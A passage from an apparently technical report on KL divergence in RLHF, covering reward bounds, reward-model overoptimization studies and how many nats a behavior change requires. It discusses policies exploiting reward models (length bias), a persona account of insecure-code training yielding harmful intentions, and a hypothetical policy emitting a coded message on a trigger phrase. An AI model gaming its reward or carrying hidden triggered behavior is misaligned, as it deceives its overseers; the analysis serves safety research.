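The ratings barely differ, and without error ranges the differences could be due to chance. The gains on GSM8K and GPQA are larger. None of these scores measures how closely J-BOND approaches the efficiency of best-of-n sampling, because the Gemma experiments compare it only with other trained policies.

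Two training runs can reach the same reward with different amounts of divergence. Sessa and colleagues trained Gemma 7B once with the slowly moving anchor and once with an anchor that they replaced every 50 steps. The reward rose equally fast in both runs, but the divergence was significantly lower with the slowly moving anchor.

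## How much reward the divergence buys and when more of it does harm

The KL divergence limits how far training can raise the average reward. If the reference model's scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average can rise by at most σ√(2·KL), or about 5.3σ at 14 nats. This limit applies to the proxy reward, the score that training optimizes. The gold reward, the human judgment or better score that the proxy approximates, usually rises at first and then falls as the divergence grows.

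### The best policy for a given penalty

As a formula, the best policy for a given β is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this formula for r and substituting the result into the objective shows why no other policy does better:

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

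The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and lowers the total otherwise.

Suppose the reference model's scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gain in reward then follows in three steps:

1. Multiplying the bell curve by e^(r/β) gives another bell curve of the same width, centered at μ + σ²/β. The average reward therefore rises by σ²/β.
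2. The reweighting depends only on the score, so the divergence between the two policies equals the divergence between the two bell curves. For curves of equal width, that is the squared distance between their centers divided by 2σ², which gives σ²/(2β²).
3. Eliminating β from the two results gives a gain of σ√(2·KL).

Halving β doubles the gain and quadruples the divergence. The penalty paid, β times the divergence, is always half of the reward gained.

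| KL (nats) | Gain in average reward | Win rate according to the reward model | Gain from one more nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4σ | 84% | 0.59σ |
| 4 | 2.8σ | 97.7% | 0.33σ |
| 10 | 4.5σ | 99.9% | 0.22σ |
| 14 | 5.3σ | 99.99% | 0.19σ |
| 100 | 14.1σ | Nearly 100% | 0.07σ |

By about 4 nats, the policy wins nearly every comparison with the reference model, and further divergence mostly widens the margin. Best-of-n sampling achieves nearly the same gains. If scores are normally distributed, best-of-8 raises the average score by 1.42 standard deviations at a divergence of 1.2 nats, compared with 1.55 for the best possible policy at that divergence.

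The bell-curve assumption is unreliable at very low penalties. For Ziegler and colleagues' Reddit summaries, with a β of 0.03 and a σ of 1, the formulas give a best policy 556 nats from the reference model, with an average reward 33σ higher. Real scores are very unlikely to follow a bell curve that far out, and a training run would normally stop long before reaching that policy.

### The ceiling, and what happens with heavier tails

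*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that no policy, however it was trained, can raise the average reward by more than σ√(2·KL) if the reference model's scores are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme scores are no more common than a bell curve allows. Formally, if r is the score of a reference model output and μ is the mean score, the average of e^(λ(r−μ)) must be at most e^(λ²σ²/2) for every λ.

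The limit follows from the equation for the penalized objective. Because KL(π ‖ π*) is never negative, the gain in average reward is at most

β · KL + β · log(average of e^((r−μ)/β)) ≤ β · KL + σ²/(2β)

This holds for every positive β. The right-hand side is smallest when β = σ/√(2·KL), where it equals σ√(2·KL). For 14 nats, that is √28 ≈ 5.29 times σ. Mroueh stresses that no training algorithm can exceed this limit, because it depends only on how the reference model's scores are distributed.

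The σ in the limit can be much larger than the standard deviation. Suppose a reference model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. If a solution scores 10 and everything else scores 0, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.1. A policy can always solve the problem with a divergence of 9.2 nats, which raises the average reward by nearly 10 points, or 100 standard deviations. The 5.3σ figure is therefore a poor guide for rewards that are usually zero and occasionally large.

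For scores with somewhat heavier tails than a bell curve, which mathematicians call sub-gamma, Mroueh gives a higher limit:

gain ≤ σ√(2·KL) + c · KL

The constant c measures how heavy the tail is. At large divergences, the second term dominates and the limit grows in proportion to KL. For example, if the scores follow an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1, 14 nats can add 16.9 instead of 5.3.

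With heavier tails still, there may be no limit to the average reward a policy can reach at a given divergence. Suppose the share of reference responses scoring above t is 1/t³, for every t above 1. One response in 10¹⁸ then scores above a million. A policy that gives such a response 1 percent of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, has a divergence of only 0.36 nats, but its average reward is over 10,000. If those huge scores are the reward model's mistakes, the policy gets a high proxy reward while 99 percent of its responses are no better than before. A KL penalty does little to prevent this.

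Samples from the reference model can't easily rule this out. If scores follow a bell curve, only about one response in 16 million scores at least 5.3σ above the mean, so a thousand samples provide almost no information about the scores a 14-nat policy could reach.

Mroueh derives a second limit, which uses the spread of the trained policy's scores and the KL divergence in the reference-first order. The lower of the two limits applies. If the policy's scores are half as spread out as the reference model's and the divergence is 14 nats in both orders, the maximum gain falls from 5.3σ to 2.6σ.

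### Reward in actual training runs

Anthropic's 2022 dialogue runs showed the square-root pattern before anyone had proved the limit. During training, the proxy reward was roughly linear in √KL. The researchers explained this with the small-change argument behind the inverse-square rule for β. That argument doesn't require a bell curve, but it applies only while the policy stays near its starting point.

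The researchers also found that the lines for models of different sizes were roughly parallel when they used the same reward model to train and score them all. A run with a small model could therefore help predict a larger model's gain in reward. They guessed that the line might be an upper limit on reward, and Mroueh later gave conditions under which such a limit exists.

Reward that follows a straight line can still be well below the maximum its divergence allows. If the reference model's scores follow a bell curve, a gain of g standard deviations requires a divergence of at least g²/2 nats. A run that gains 2 standard deviations at 14 nats could have done so with 2 nats, so the other 12 went into changes that didn't raise the reward. Anyone who reports a divergence can make this check possible by also reporting the gain in reward and the standard deviation of the reference model's scores.

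Anthropic's researchers also tested whether the gains were real. They split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one to train the policy. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the unused model gave lower scores. Larger reward models were more robust. The test may miss errors that both reward models share, but it needs no new human labels.

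### How the gold reward rises and falls

Measuring the gold reward throughout a training run takes many human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as their gold reward model instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

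The researchers then optimized against each proxy with best-of-n sampling and with PPO without a KL penalty, usually starting from a 1.2-billion-parameter SFT model. They scored the resulting responses with the gold model, which they did not use for optimization. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy's average was zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

They fitted a formula for the gold reward to each method. With d = √KL, the formulas are

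best-of-n: gold reward = d · (A − B · d)

PPO: gold reward = d · (A − B · log d)

A and B are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. (They are α and β in the paper, but this report uses β for the penalty coefficient.) In both formulas, A causes the rise and B the eventual fall.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, before extending the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new results well. They didn't test the PPO formula this way, and it can't be right near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

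### Where the peak lies

Setting the slope of each formula to zero gives the divergence at which the gold reward peaks:

| Method | KL at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | KL at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | (A/2B)² | A²/(4B) | 4 times the peak KL |
| PPO | e^(2A/B − 2) | B · e^(A/B − 1) | 7.4 times the peak KL |

The formulas also show how much gold reward is lost by missing the peak. The next table gives the gold reward as a share of its highest value.

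| KL reached | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the peak KL | 53% | 68% |
| One-quarter | 75% | 85% |
| One-half | 91% | 95% |
| Twice the peak KL | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Stopping at a quarter of the divergence at which reward peaks still keeps most of the gain, while going to four times that divergence loses much or all of it. If the location of the peak is uncertain, it is safer to stop early.

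The position of the peak depends heavily on the reward model. In the PPO runs, one value of A fitted every size of proxy reward model, while B fell steadily as the proxy grew. Because the ratio A/B appears in an exponent, a small change in B can move the peak a long way. In a hypothetical case where A is 1, lowering B from 0.35 to 0.30 moves the peak from 41 nats to 106. A divergence that is safe for one reward model may therefore be far too high or needlessly low for another.

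With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, more comparison data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. Training four times on the same comparisons didn't improve the gold reward, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

The size of the policy made much less difference. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. Because the comparison covered only two sizes, it is weak evidence for a general rule.

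### Why the gold reward falls

Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Selecting for a high proxy reward then selects partly for gold reward and partly for noise. The share of the proxy gain that is real equals the gold reward's variance divided by the proxy's variance. If the noise and the gold reward have equal variance, half of the gain is real. At 14 nats, the gold reward could then rise by at most 3.7 of its own standard deviations instead of the 5.3 possible without noise, but it would keep rising with the proxy.

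Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to the reward model's failures on unfamiliar responses. As the policy moves away from the starting model, it writes more text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. In other experiments with InstructGPT's setup, the researchers saw optimized policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

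A simple argument supports this account. If the proxy's error never exceeds ε on any response, the gold gain can't fall more than 2ε behind the proxy gain. A gold reward that keeps falling while the proxy reward rises therefore requires errors that grow as the policy moves. Mroueh derives a similar result for penalized training, in which the square-root limit falls by a term proportional to a KL divergence if the proxy overestimates quality by an amount that grows with the divergence. The result resembles the best-of-n formula, but the proof assumes that the overestimate grows.

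Collecting new comparisons during training can delay the fall in gold reward. Suppose researchers divide a PPO run into k rounds and retrain the reward model before each one, using comparisons of the current policy's responses. Gao and colleagues calculate that this adds B · d · log k to the final gold reward if A and B stay the same and each round adds equally to d. The peak would then move to k² times the original divergence, so four rounds would move it from 10 nats to 160. The assumptions must fail for large k, and Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction.

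The gold reward model that Gao and colleagues used is an imperfect stand-in for people. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", it scored an answer about a pothole 0.55 and the correct answer, "A sponge", 0.48. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from a larger model of the same family, and the two probably share some errors, so human ratings could fall sooner than the gold scores did. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas may fail for more capable models that deliberately manipulate the reward model, which their models could not do.

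### The test with human judges

OpenAI had already seen the same rise and fall with human labelers. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, it trained a series of policies against its third reward model with different penalty coefficients. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the Reddit posters' own summaries.

Light optimization produced summaries that the labelers liked better. As optimization continued, the labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with their preferences.

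The most extreme policy singled out in the paper had diverged from the SFT model by 250 nats. For a 48-token summary, that is 5.2 nats per token, so each token is typically about 180 times as likely under the policy as under the SFT model. OpenAI's final summarizers, which used a reward model trained on more comparisons, diverged by 14 and 18 nats.

The gains at those divergences were large. Labelers preferred the 18-nat policy's summaries to the posters' own 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for an SFT model ten times its size. The larger, 14-nat policy did better still, but its summaries were longer than the posters'. The researchers estimated that adjusting for length lowered its preference rate by roughly 5 points, to about 65 percent. In these tests, each model always chose its most likely next token, so the labelers saw less variety than there is in the full distribution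 that the KL figure describes.

The reward models showed a bias toward length before any policy was trained against them. When people improved summaries and made them shorter, other people preferred the edited version about three-quarters of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it less than two-thirds of the time. A policy can exploit this kind of bias to earn more reward by writing longer summaries, whether or not the extra words help.

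The larger reward model also agreed with labelers less often on pairs of summaries from the trained policy (62 percent) than on pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model (70 percent). But the labelers' agreement with one another fell too, from 71 to 60 percent, although the second figure has a margin of about 6 points. Some of the decline may be because good summaries are harder to rank, so lower accuracy alone doesn't prove that the policy is exploiting the reward model.

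The effect also depends on which score is optimized, so the same number of nats can produce a clear improvement with one score and a decline with another. The researchers used best-of-n sampling, with n up to 2,048 (about 6.6 nats), to optimize summaries for three of their reward models and for ROUGE, an older measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Human preference peaked sooner with ROUGE, and at a much lower level.

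### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Methods such as DPO have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but they still show the same rise and fall. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β for each method and model size. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries from the dataset.

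For all three methods, the win rate rose with the KL divergence and then fell. The runs with the weakest constraints often did best after a quarter of the data, and further training increased the divergence and lowered the win rate. IPO ended at lower divergences than the other two for the same β and was less prone to overoptimization. A smaller experiment with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data showed similar curves.

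Rafailov and colleagues found that the PPO formula from the earlier work fitted their win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in √KL, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the PPO formula. Their data therefore confirm a peak in win rate but don't show which of the two formulas is right.

Model size mattered more here than in the PPO experiments. Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further and began to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization. One likely reason is that in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, since its log-ratios define an implicit reward. A larger policy is therefore also a larger reward model, and larger reward models made overoptimization less severe in the PPO experiments.

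When there is no separate reward model, the decline happens because the loss depends only on the responses in the training pairs. Rafailov and colleagues give a small example with three possible responses. The data contain two comparisons, one in which the first response beats the second and one in which the second beats the first. If the reference model gives all three equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the first two are equally likely. A policy can meet this condition by giving each of them half its probability, or by giving almost all of it to the third response, which is in neither comparison, and splitting the rest evenly between the first two.

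This drift also occurred in a toy model that chose one of three actions at each step. Training on a single preference with each of the three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking responses was a good guide to the win rate, so finding its peak requires judging samples from several checkpoints. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but didn't prevent the decline, so the models also exploited features other than length.

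### Whether the KL penalty improves the trade-off

Gao and colleagues tested whether the KL penalty improves responses at a given divergence. They used several penalty coefficients to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size. At equal divergence, the penalized policies had higher proxy rewards, but their gold rewards were no higher.

In this setup, the penalty worked like early stopping. An unpenalized run passed through the same combinations of divergence and gold reward, so anyone who could measure the gold reward during training could have stopped that run where the penalized one settled. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be particularly sensitive to their training settings. They also couldn't explain why PPO's own limit on updates seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

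Çağatan and Akgün provide evidence for the penalty. Their 2.8-billion-parameter model trained well with the penalty, but with the entropy bonus it always ended up worse than the SFT model, even at much lower learning rates.

They also reversed the bonus to reward predictable responses. This prevented overoptimization in the 1-billion-parameter model, even at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Small coefficients stalled the larger model's learning, and large ones led to overoptimization again.

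These results don't contradict the earlier finding. Çağatan and Akgün show that the penalty can keep a run from going too far, which early stopping would also do, but they didn't compare the quality of penalized and unpenalized policies at equal KL. Several of the methods above, including less noisy gradient estimates and J-BOND, achieve more reward at a given divergence. But this is proxy reward, which the penalty also raised in the experiments by Gao and colleagues without raising the gold reward. Settling the question would take human ratings of penalized and unpenalized policies at the same divergence, with more than one reward model and several runs of each.

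Early stopping can replace the penalty only if someone knows when to stop, and a fixed KL limit is not a reliable guide. In the runs with the entropy bonus, the 1-billion- and 6.9-billion-parameter models remained stable at divergences similar to those at which the 2.8-billion-parameter model had severely overoptimized. Each setting was run only once, so chance may explain some of the difference, but the result is still a good reason to check response quality at several points in each new run instead of reusing a limit from an earlier one.

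## Which changes of behavior a given number of nats permits

The KL divergence limits how far training can have changed the frequency of any behavior, though it doesn't identify which behavior changed. OpenAI's larger summarizer diverged from its SFT model by 14 nats. A policy that far from its reference model can do something in every response that the reference model does in only one response in a million. It can also stop doing something that the reference model does in half of its responses, which takes as little as 0.69 nats. But a policy that always wrote 200 tokens, each with a probability of 1 percent under the reference model, would diverge from it by about 920 nats.

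### Testing a claim about behavior

Suppose a developer reports that training raised the share of answers that name a source from 2 to 80 percent, and that the policy ended 1.5 nats from the reference model. A reader can check whether both statements can be true:

1. Turn the behavior into a yes-or-no question about a response, such as "Does it name a source?"
2. Estimate p, the share of the reference model's responses for which the answer is yes.
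3. Estimate q, the same share for the policy, with the same prompts, temperature and length limit.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the two yes-or-no distributions.
5. Compare the result with the KL per response.

Step 4 uses the formula that gave the minimum divergence for a gain in mathematics accuracy. It holds for any behavior:

q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

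For p = 0.02 and q = 0.80, the left side is 2.6 nats. A policy 1.5 nats away can't have changed that much, so either one of the developer's numbers is wrong or the numbers come from different prompts or settings. A result below 1.5 would only have shown that the claim was possible.

Rare behaviors make step 2 difficult. If none of n reference responses shows the behavior, p is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, and putting 3/n in the formula gives a safe minimum for the divergence at any larger q. For example, if the behavior never appears in 10,000 reference responses, a policy that shows it half the time must have diverged by at least 3.4 nats. If the behavior is one exact text, the reference model's probability for it can be computed without sampling.

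### Why merging outcomes never increases KL

The inequality compares only two groups of responses, those with the behavior and those without it, while the full KL divergence compares every response separately. In this example, the behavior is apologizing:

| Response | Reference probability | Policy probability | Contribution to KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology, first wording | 10% | 30% | 0.330 |
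| Apology, second wording | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| No apology | 80% | 60% | −0.173 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.157 |

Merging the two apologies leaves a change from 20 to 40 percent, with a divergence of 0.105 nats. The missing 0.052 nats came from the policy's new preference for the first wording, which the merged figures hide. In general,

KL = two-outcome divergence + q · KL(among responses with the behavior) + (1 − q) · KL(among the others)

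The last two terms can't be negative, so the two-outcome divergence can't exceed the total. It equals the total when the policy changes how often the behavior occurs but not the relative frequencies within each group.

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) states the data-processing inequality: transforming data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. For example, someone who learns only whether a response contains an apology has no more evidence about which model wrote it than someone who reads the whole text.

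Mroueh notes that the rule also covers transformations with a random element, so a fallible human or automated judge can answer the question in step 1. Errors weaken the test but don't invalidate it. Suppose a behavior rises from one in a million responses to half of them, which requires at least 6.2 nats. If the judge also flags 1 percent of the responses that don't show the behavior, the flagged share rises from 1 to 50.5 percent, and the formula gives a minimum of only 1.6 nats.

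Gerchinovitz and colleagues extend the inequality to scores between 0 and 1, with average scores in place of p and q. Raising an average rudeness score from 0.01 to 0.30 therefore requires a KL divergence of at least 0.78 nats. (For scores with no upper limit, the σ√(2·KL) bound on average reward serves a similar purpose.) They also show that when the question differs from prompt to prompt, as it does for the behavior "gives the wrong answer", the averages of p and q over the prompts obey the same inequality, with the average KL on the right.

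### Producing rare behavior and suppressing common behavior

| Frequency under the reference model | Frequency under the policy | Minimum KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1% | 0.08 |
| One in a million | 50% | 6.2 |
| One in a million | 99% | 13.6 |
| 50% | One in a million | 0.69 |
| 90% | Never | 2.3 |
| 99% | Never | 4.6 |

Raising a behavior from one in a million responses to half of them takes nine times as many nats as the reverse change. KL divergence averages the log-ratio over the responses that the policy writes. If training makes a common behavior rare, the policy almost never writes the responses that became less likely, so they add little to the average. The other responses only become twice as likely if the behavior originally appeared half the time. To produce a one-in-a-million behavior half the time, the policy must make those responses 500,000 times as likely,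 and they then make up half of what it writes.

Suppressing a behavior takes many nats only when few of the starting model's responses lack it. Removing something found in 99 percent of responses means always giving one of the other 1 percent, which requires log 100, or 4.6 nats. Dropping ten unrelated habits, each found in half of the responses, requires 6.9 nats, because only about one response in 1,000 has none of them.

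A low KL figure is therefore weak evidence that training left a common behavior intact, and a poor guide to whether an unwanted behavior has disappeared. If a behavior starts at 50 percent, reducing it to one in a million takes only about a hundred-thousandth of a nat less than eliminating it. Whether the behavior is rare or gone can still matter in use, because a different prompt may bring a rare behavior back, as *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) argues.

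When the reference model comes first in the KL divergence, the values are reversed. Cutting a behavior from 50 percent to one in a million then takes 6.2 nats, and raising it from one in a million to 50 percent takes 0.69. Eliminating any behavior makes the divergence infinite.

### Conditioning on an event

The cheapest way to make a behavior certain is to keep the reference model's responses that show it, discard the others and rescale. Mathematicians call this conditioning, and sampling until a response reaches a fixed score is one example of it. If the behavior has probability p, every remaining response becomes 1/p times as likely, so the cost is exactly

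KL = −log p

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. The target distribution gives zero probability to any response with a curse word and keeps the others in their original proportions. Its KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.05 nats if 5 percent of the reference model's responses contain a curse, and about 3 nats if 95 percent do.

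Sampling from the reference model until a response is acceptable produces this distribution without any training. At 14 nats, this takes about 1.2 million attempts on average, so 14 nats is enough to enforce any requirement that at least one in 1.2 million reference responses meets. For example, it can enforce 20 independent yes-or-no requirements at once, if half of the reference responses meet each one.

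The number of nats a change of behavior requires depends on the prompt. Always answering in French requires almost none when the question is in French. If the reference model answers English questions in French once in 100,000 times, always answering those questions in French requires 11.5 nats per question.

### Selecting a style or character

A change that affects every sentence of a response can still be cheap. Suppose the reference model's responses come from a mixture of styles, and one style has weight w. If π_style is the distribution of responses in that style, then for every response y,

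π_ref(y|x) ≥ w · π_style(y|x)

If the reference model is a mixture of styles and one style has weight w, the ratio π_style/π_ref can never exceed 1/w. A policy that always writes in that style therefore has a KL divergence of at most −log w from the reference model, regardless of response length. For a style with a weight of one in 1,000, the limit is about 6.9 nats.

The total stays low because the reference model's predictions depend on the text so far. Suppose a formal style has a weight of 1 percent and a casual style has the other 99, and each token of a formal response is three times as likely under the formal style as under the casual one. The log-ratio of a formal response then grows like this:

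| Tokens written | Total log-ratio (nats) | Weight of the formal style, given the text so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.08 | 2.9% |
| 3 | 3.06 | 21% |
| 5 | 4.26 | 71% |
| 10 | 4.60 | 99.8% |
| 500 | 4.61 | Nearly 100% |

After ten formal tokens, the reference model would almost certainly continue formally too, so the other 490 add almost nothing.

Several accounts treat language models as mixtures of this kind. Wolf and colleagues write a model's distribution as a weighted sum of components, such as one for each source of training text. Some components may be polite and others toxic, and a prompt can change their weights considerably. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. *R²A* (2026) gives a formula with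 two distributions, one over personas given the task and instructions, and one over outputs given the persona.

If these accounts are roughly right, a single shift of −log w nats toward a character can change many behaviors at once, because the model takes on all of that character's habits. Marks and colleagues use this idea to explain why models trained to write insecure code have later expressed a wish to harm people. On their account, the training examples make malicious characters more likely, and such characters also behave badly elsewhere.

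The character that developers want may not be in the mixture, however. *The Persona Selection Model* leaves open how completely selection explains an assistant's behavior. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a view in which later training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers, which leaves no single weight to put into the formula. The bound can allow for an imperfect match:

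KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ −log w + KL(π ‖ π_style)

If the closest style already in the starting model has a weight of one in 1,000, and the policy differs from that style by 0.02 nats per token, the KL divergence over a 300-token response is at most about 13 nats. The style's weight accounts for 6.9 of these and the per-token difference for 6. Over 3,000 tokens, the limit rises to 67 nats, of which 60 come from the per-token difference.

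### An experiment with a fixed budget

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) limited how far a policy could diverge from its pretrained model and looked at where in the text it diverged. The pretrained model, Mixtral-8x7B, wrote a student's side of a conversation, and a policy built on the same model wrote the teacher's. The policy earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive. Each conversation ran to 256 tokens, and the policy's total divergence from Mixtral could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

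The 20-nat policies learned to send empty replies. The student then tended to send empty replies too, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5 out of 1. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, because once both sides had been silent for a while, Mixtral itself was likely to continue the silence. These policies also switched from double to single spacing, which added divergence only once and fitted more rewarded replies into the conversation. The 10-nat policies used almost all of their 10 nats to move toward silence but couldn't produce it reliably.

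In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 10-nat policies' 85 percent of the time and to the 20-nat policies' 89 percent of the time. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, empty replies were about as common at 10 nats and more common at 20, even though the KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider total rather than per-token KL. They had only seven runs and discarded one because the policy had learned too little, but the result matches what the mixture bound predicts for a pattern that the reference model continues by itself.

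The experiment also shows why p has to come from the reference model rather than its training data. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behavior certain if the reference model gives it a probability of one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations collected for training has a silent teacher. They suggest that a model trained to imitate people gives too much probability to simple behaviors that people never show, because its data can't rule them out, and that reinforcement learning then amplifies those behaviors.

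For one idealized predictor, a small KL limit provably permits a switch from imitating people to pursuing reward. The predictor mixes all possible computer programs and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. For every program that imitates people, the mixture contains a slightly longer one that imitates them until some new kind of event occurs and then pursues reward. If the switch takes 20 extra bits, the longer programs have about a millionth of the weight of the originals, so selecting them produces a KL divergence of at most about 14 nats, however long they run afterward. No real model is such a predictor, and the 20 bits are only an illustration, but the proof does show that imitating trustworthy people isn't enough to make a KL limit safe.

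### Changes paid for at every token

Selection takes few nats only if the reference model continues a pattern once a response has started it. Suppose a reference model uses British spelling in 10 percent of its responses and American spelling in the rest, and never mixes them. A policy that always uses British spelling diverges by at most 2.3 nats, even if a response contains 20 affected words. If the reference model instead spelled each word independently, with the same 10 percent chance of British spelling, each of the 20 words would add 2.3 nats, for a total of 46.

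The most expensive changes use tokens that remain unlikely whatever came before them. If a policy always writes a particular sequence of 200 tokens, and each has a probability of 1 percent under the reference model given the earlier ones, the cost is

200 × log 100 ≈ 921 nats

Training a model to produce a coded message could require many nats, since the first half of the message may not help the reference model predict the second. A single word repeated 200 times would require far fewer, because after a few repetitions the reference model assigns a high probability to the next one.

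Plotting cumulative divergence against position in the response helps to distinguish the two kinds of change. The curve rises early and then levels off for a selection, but keeps climbing for a change that adds divergence at every token. The total for the whole response can't distinguish them, since 14 nats over 48 tokens could come from a single selection at odds of one in 1.2 million or from a steady 0.29 nats per token.

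### The ceiling on rare behavior

For a very rare behavior, the two-outcome inequality has a simpler form that gives the highest frequency possible within a budget. Writing out the logarithms gives

KL ≥ q · log(1/p) + (1 − q) · log[1/(1 − p)] − H(q)

Here H(q) = −q · log q − (1 − q) · log(1 − q), which is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome and never exceeds log 2. The middle term is never negative, so dropping it and replacing H(q) with log 2 keeps the inequality true:

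KL ≥ q · log(1/p) − log 2

Solving for q gives the ceiling, which Gerchinovitz and colleagues call the most classical bound of this type:

q ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/p)

For example, if the reference model produces a behavior with probability p = e^−100, or about 4 in 10^44, no one would ever see it in samples from that model. At 14 nats, the trained model can produce it with probability at most 14.69/100, or about 15 percent. Solving the full inequality numerically gives a limit of 14.4 percent. The next table gives exact limits for other cases.

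| Frequency under the reference model | Highest frequency at 2 nats | Highest frequency at 14 nats |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 39% | 100% |
| One in a million | 18% | 100% |
| One in a billion | 11% | 70% |
| e^−100 | 2.1% | 14.4% |

KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, so a 14-nat policy can make some responses far more than e^14, or 1.2 million, times as likely. It can show a behavior that has probability e^−100 under the reference model in 14 percent of its responses, with log-ratios of about 98 nats, and otherwise write almost exactly as the reference model does. A histogram of log-ratios would clearly show two groups, one near 98 nats and one near zero. The e^14 limit does hold for conditioning, where every log-ratio is the same.

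The simple ceiling is of little use for common behaviors. If p is 50 percent and the divergence is 0.02 nats, it comes out above 100 percent. Gerchinovitz and colleagues give another bound that works better there:

q ≤ p + √( KL / max{log(1/p), 2} )

In this case it limits the policy to 60 percent, very close to the exact answer. For the e^−100 behavior at 14 nats, it allows 37 percent, so a reader with both formulas can use the lower result. Solving the two-outcome inequality numerically always gives the tightest limit available from p and KL alone.

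### What training is likely to find

These bounds give the largest change in a behavior that a given number of nats permits. The actual change may be smaller, because most of the divergence can come from something else, such as starting responses with a particular phrase more often.

Reinforcement learning also can only reward a behavior after sampling it. OpenAI trained its summarizers on 1 million summaries. In that many samples from the SFT model, a behavior with a probability of one in a million would appear about once, and one with a probability of one in a billion would most likely never appear. Training can still reach the rarer behavior in steps if each change to the policy makes the next one more likely. Without such steps, the behavior might never appear even if it is well within the KL budget.

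The penalty coefficient β also matters. For the best possible policy to show the e^−100 behavior 14 percent of the time, those responses must score about 98β higher than the others. At a β of 0.05, as in OpenAI's final summarization runs, that is a gap of 4.9 in log-odds, which a reward model would seldom give. At the 0.001 that Anthropic used for its dialogue models, the gap is only 0.1. When β is that small, the difficulty of finding such responses does much more to prevent them than the penalty does.

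### Averages over prompts

A reported KL divergence is usually an average over prompts, so 14 nats could mean 1,400 nats on 1 percent of the prompts and zero on the rest. On that 1 percent, the bounds would permit nearly any change of behavior, including the 921-nat coded message.

For example, a policy could write that message whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. This behavior adds 9.2 nats to the average if the phrase occurs in 1 percent of the test prompts, 0.92 nats if it occurs in 0.1 percent, and nothing if it occurs in none of them.

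The ceiling still applies to the overall frequency. If the starting model gives a behavior a probability of e^−100 on every prompt, the behavior can't appear in more than about 15 percent of all responses at an average KL divergence of 14 nats. But it could appear every time on 14 percent of the prompts and never on the rest.

### Costs over a conversation

The KL divergence of a whole conversation is the expected sum of the divergences of the policy's replies, each conditioned on the earlier messages. Ten replies at 14 nats each add up to 140 nats, which is enough for the policy to always do something that the reference model would do in only one of every e^100 conversations. The 14 nats in a single reply would not allow so large a change.

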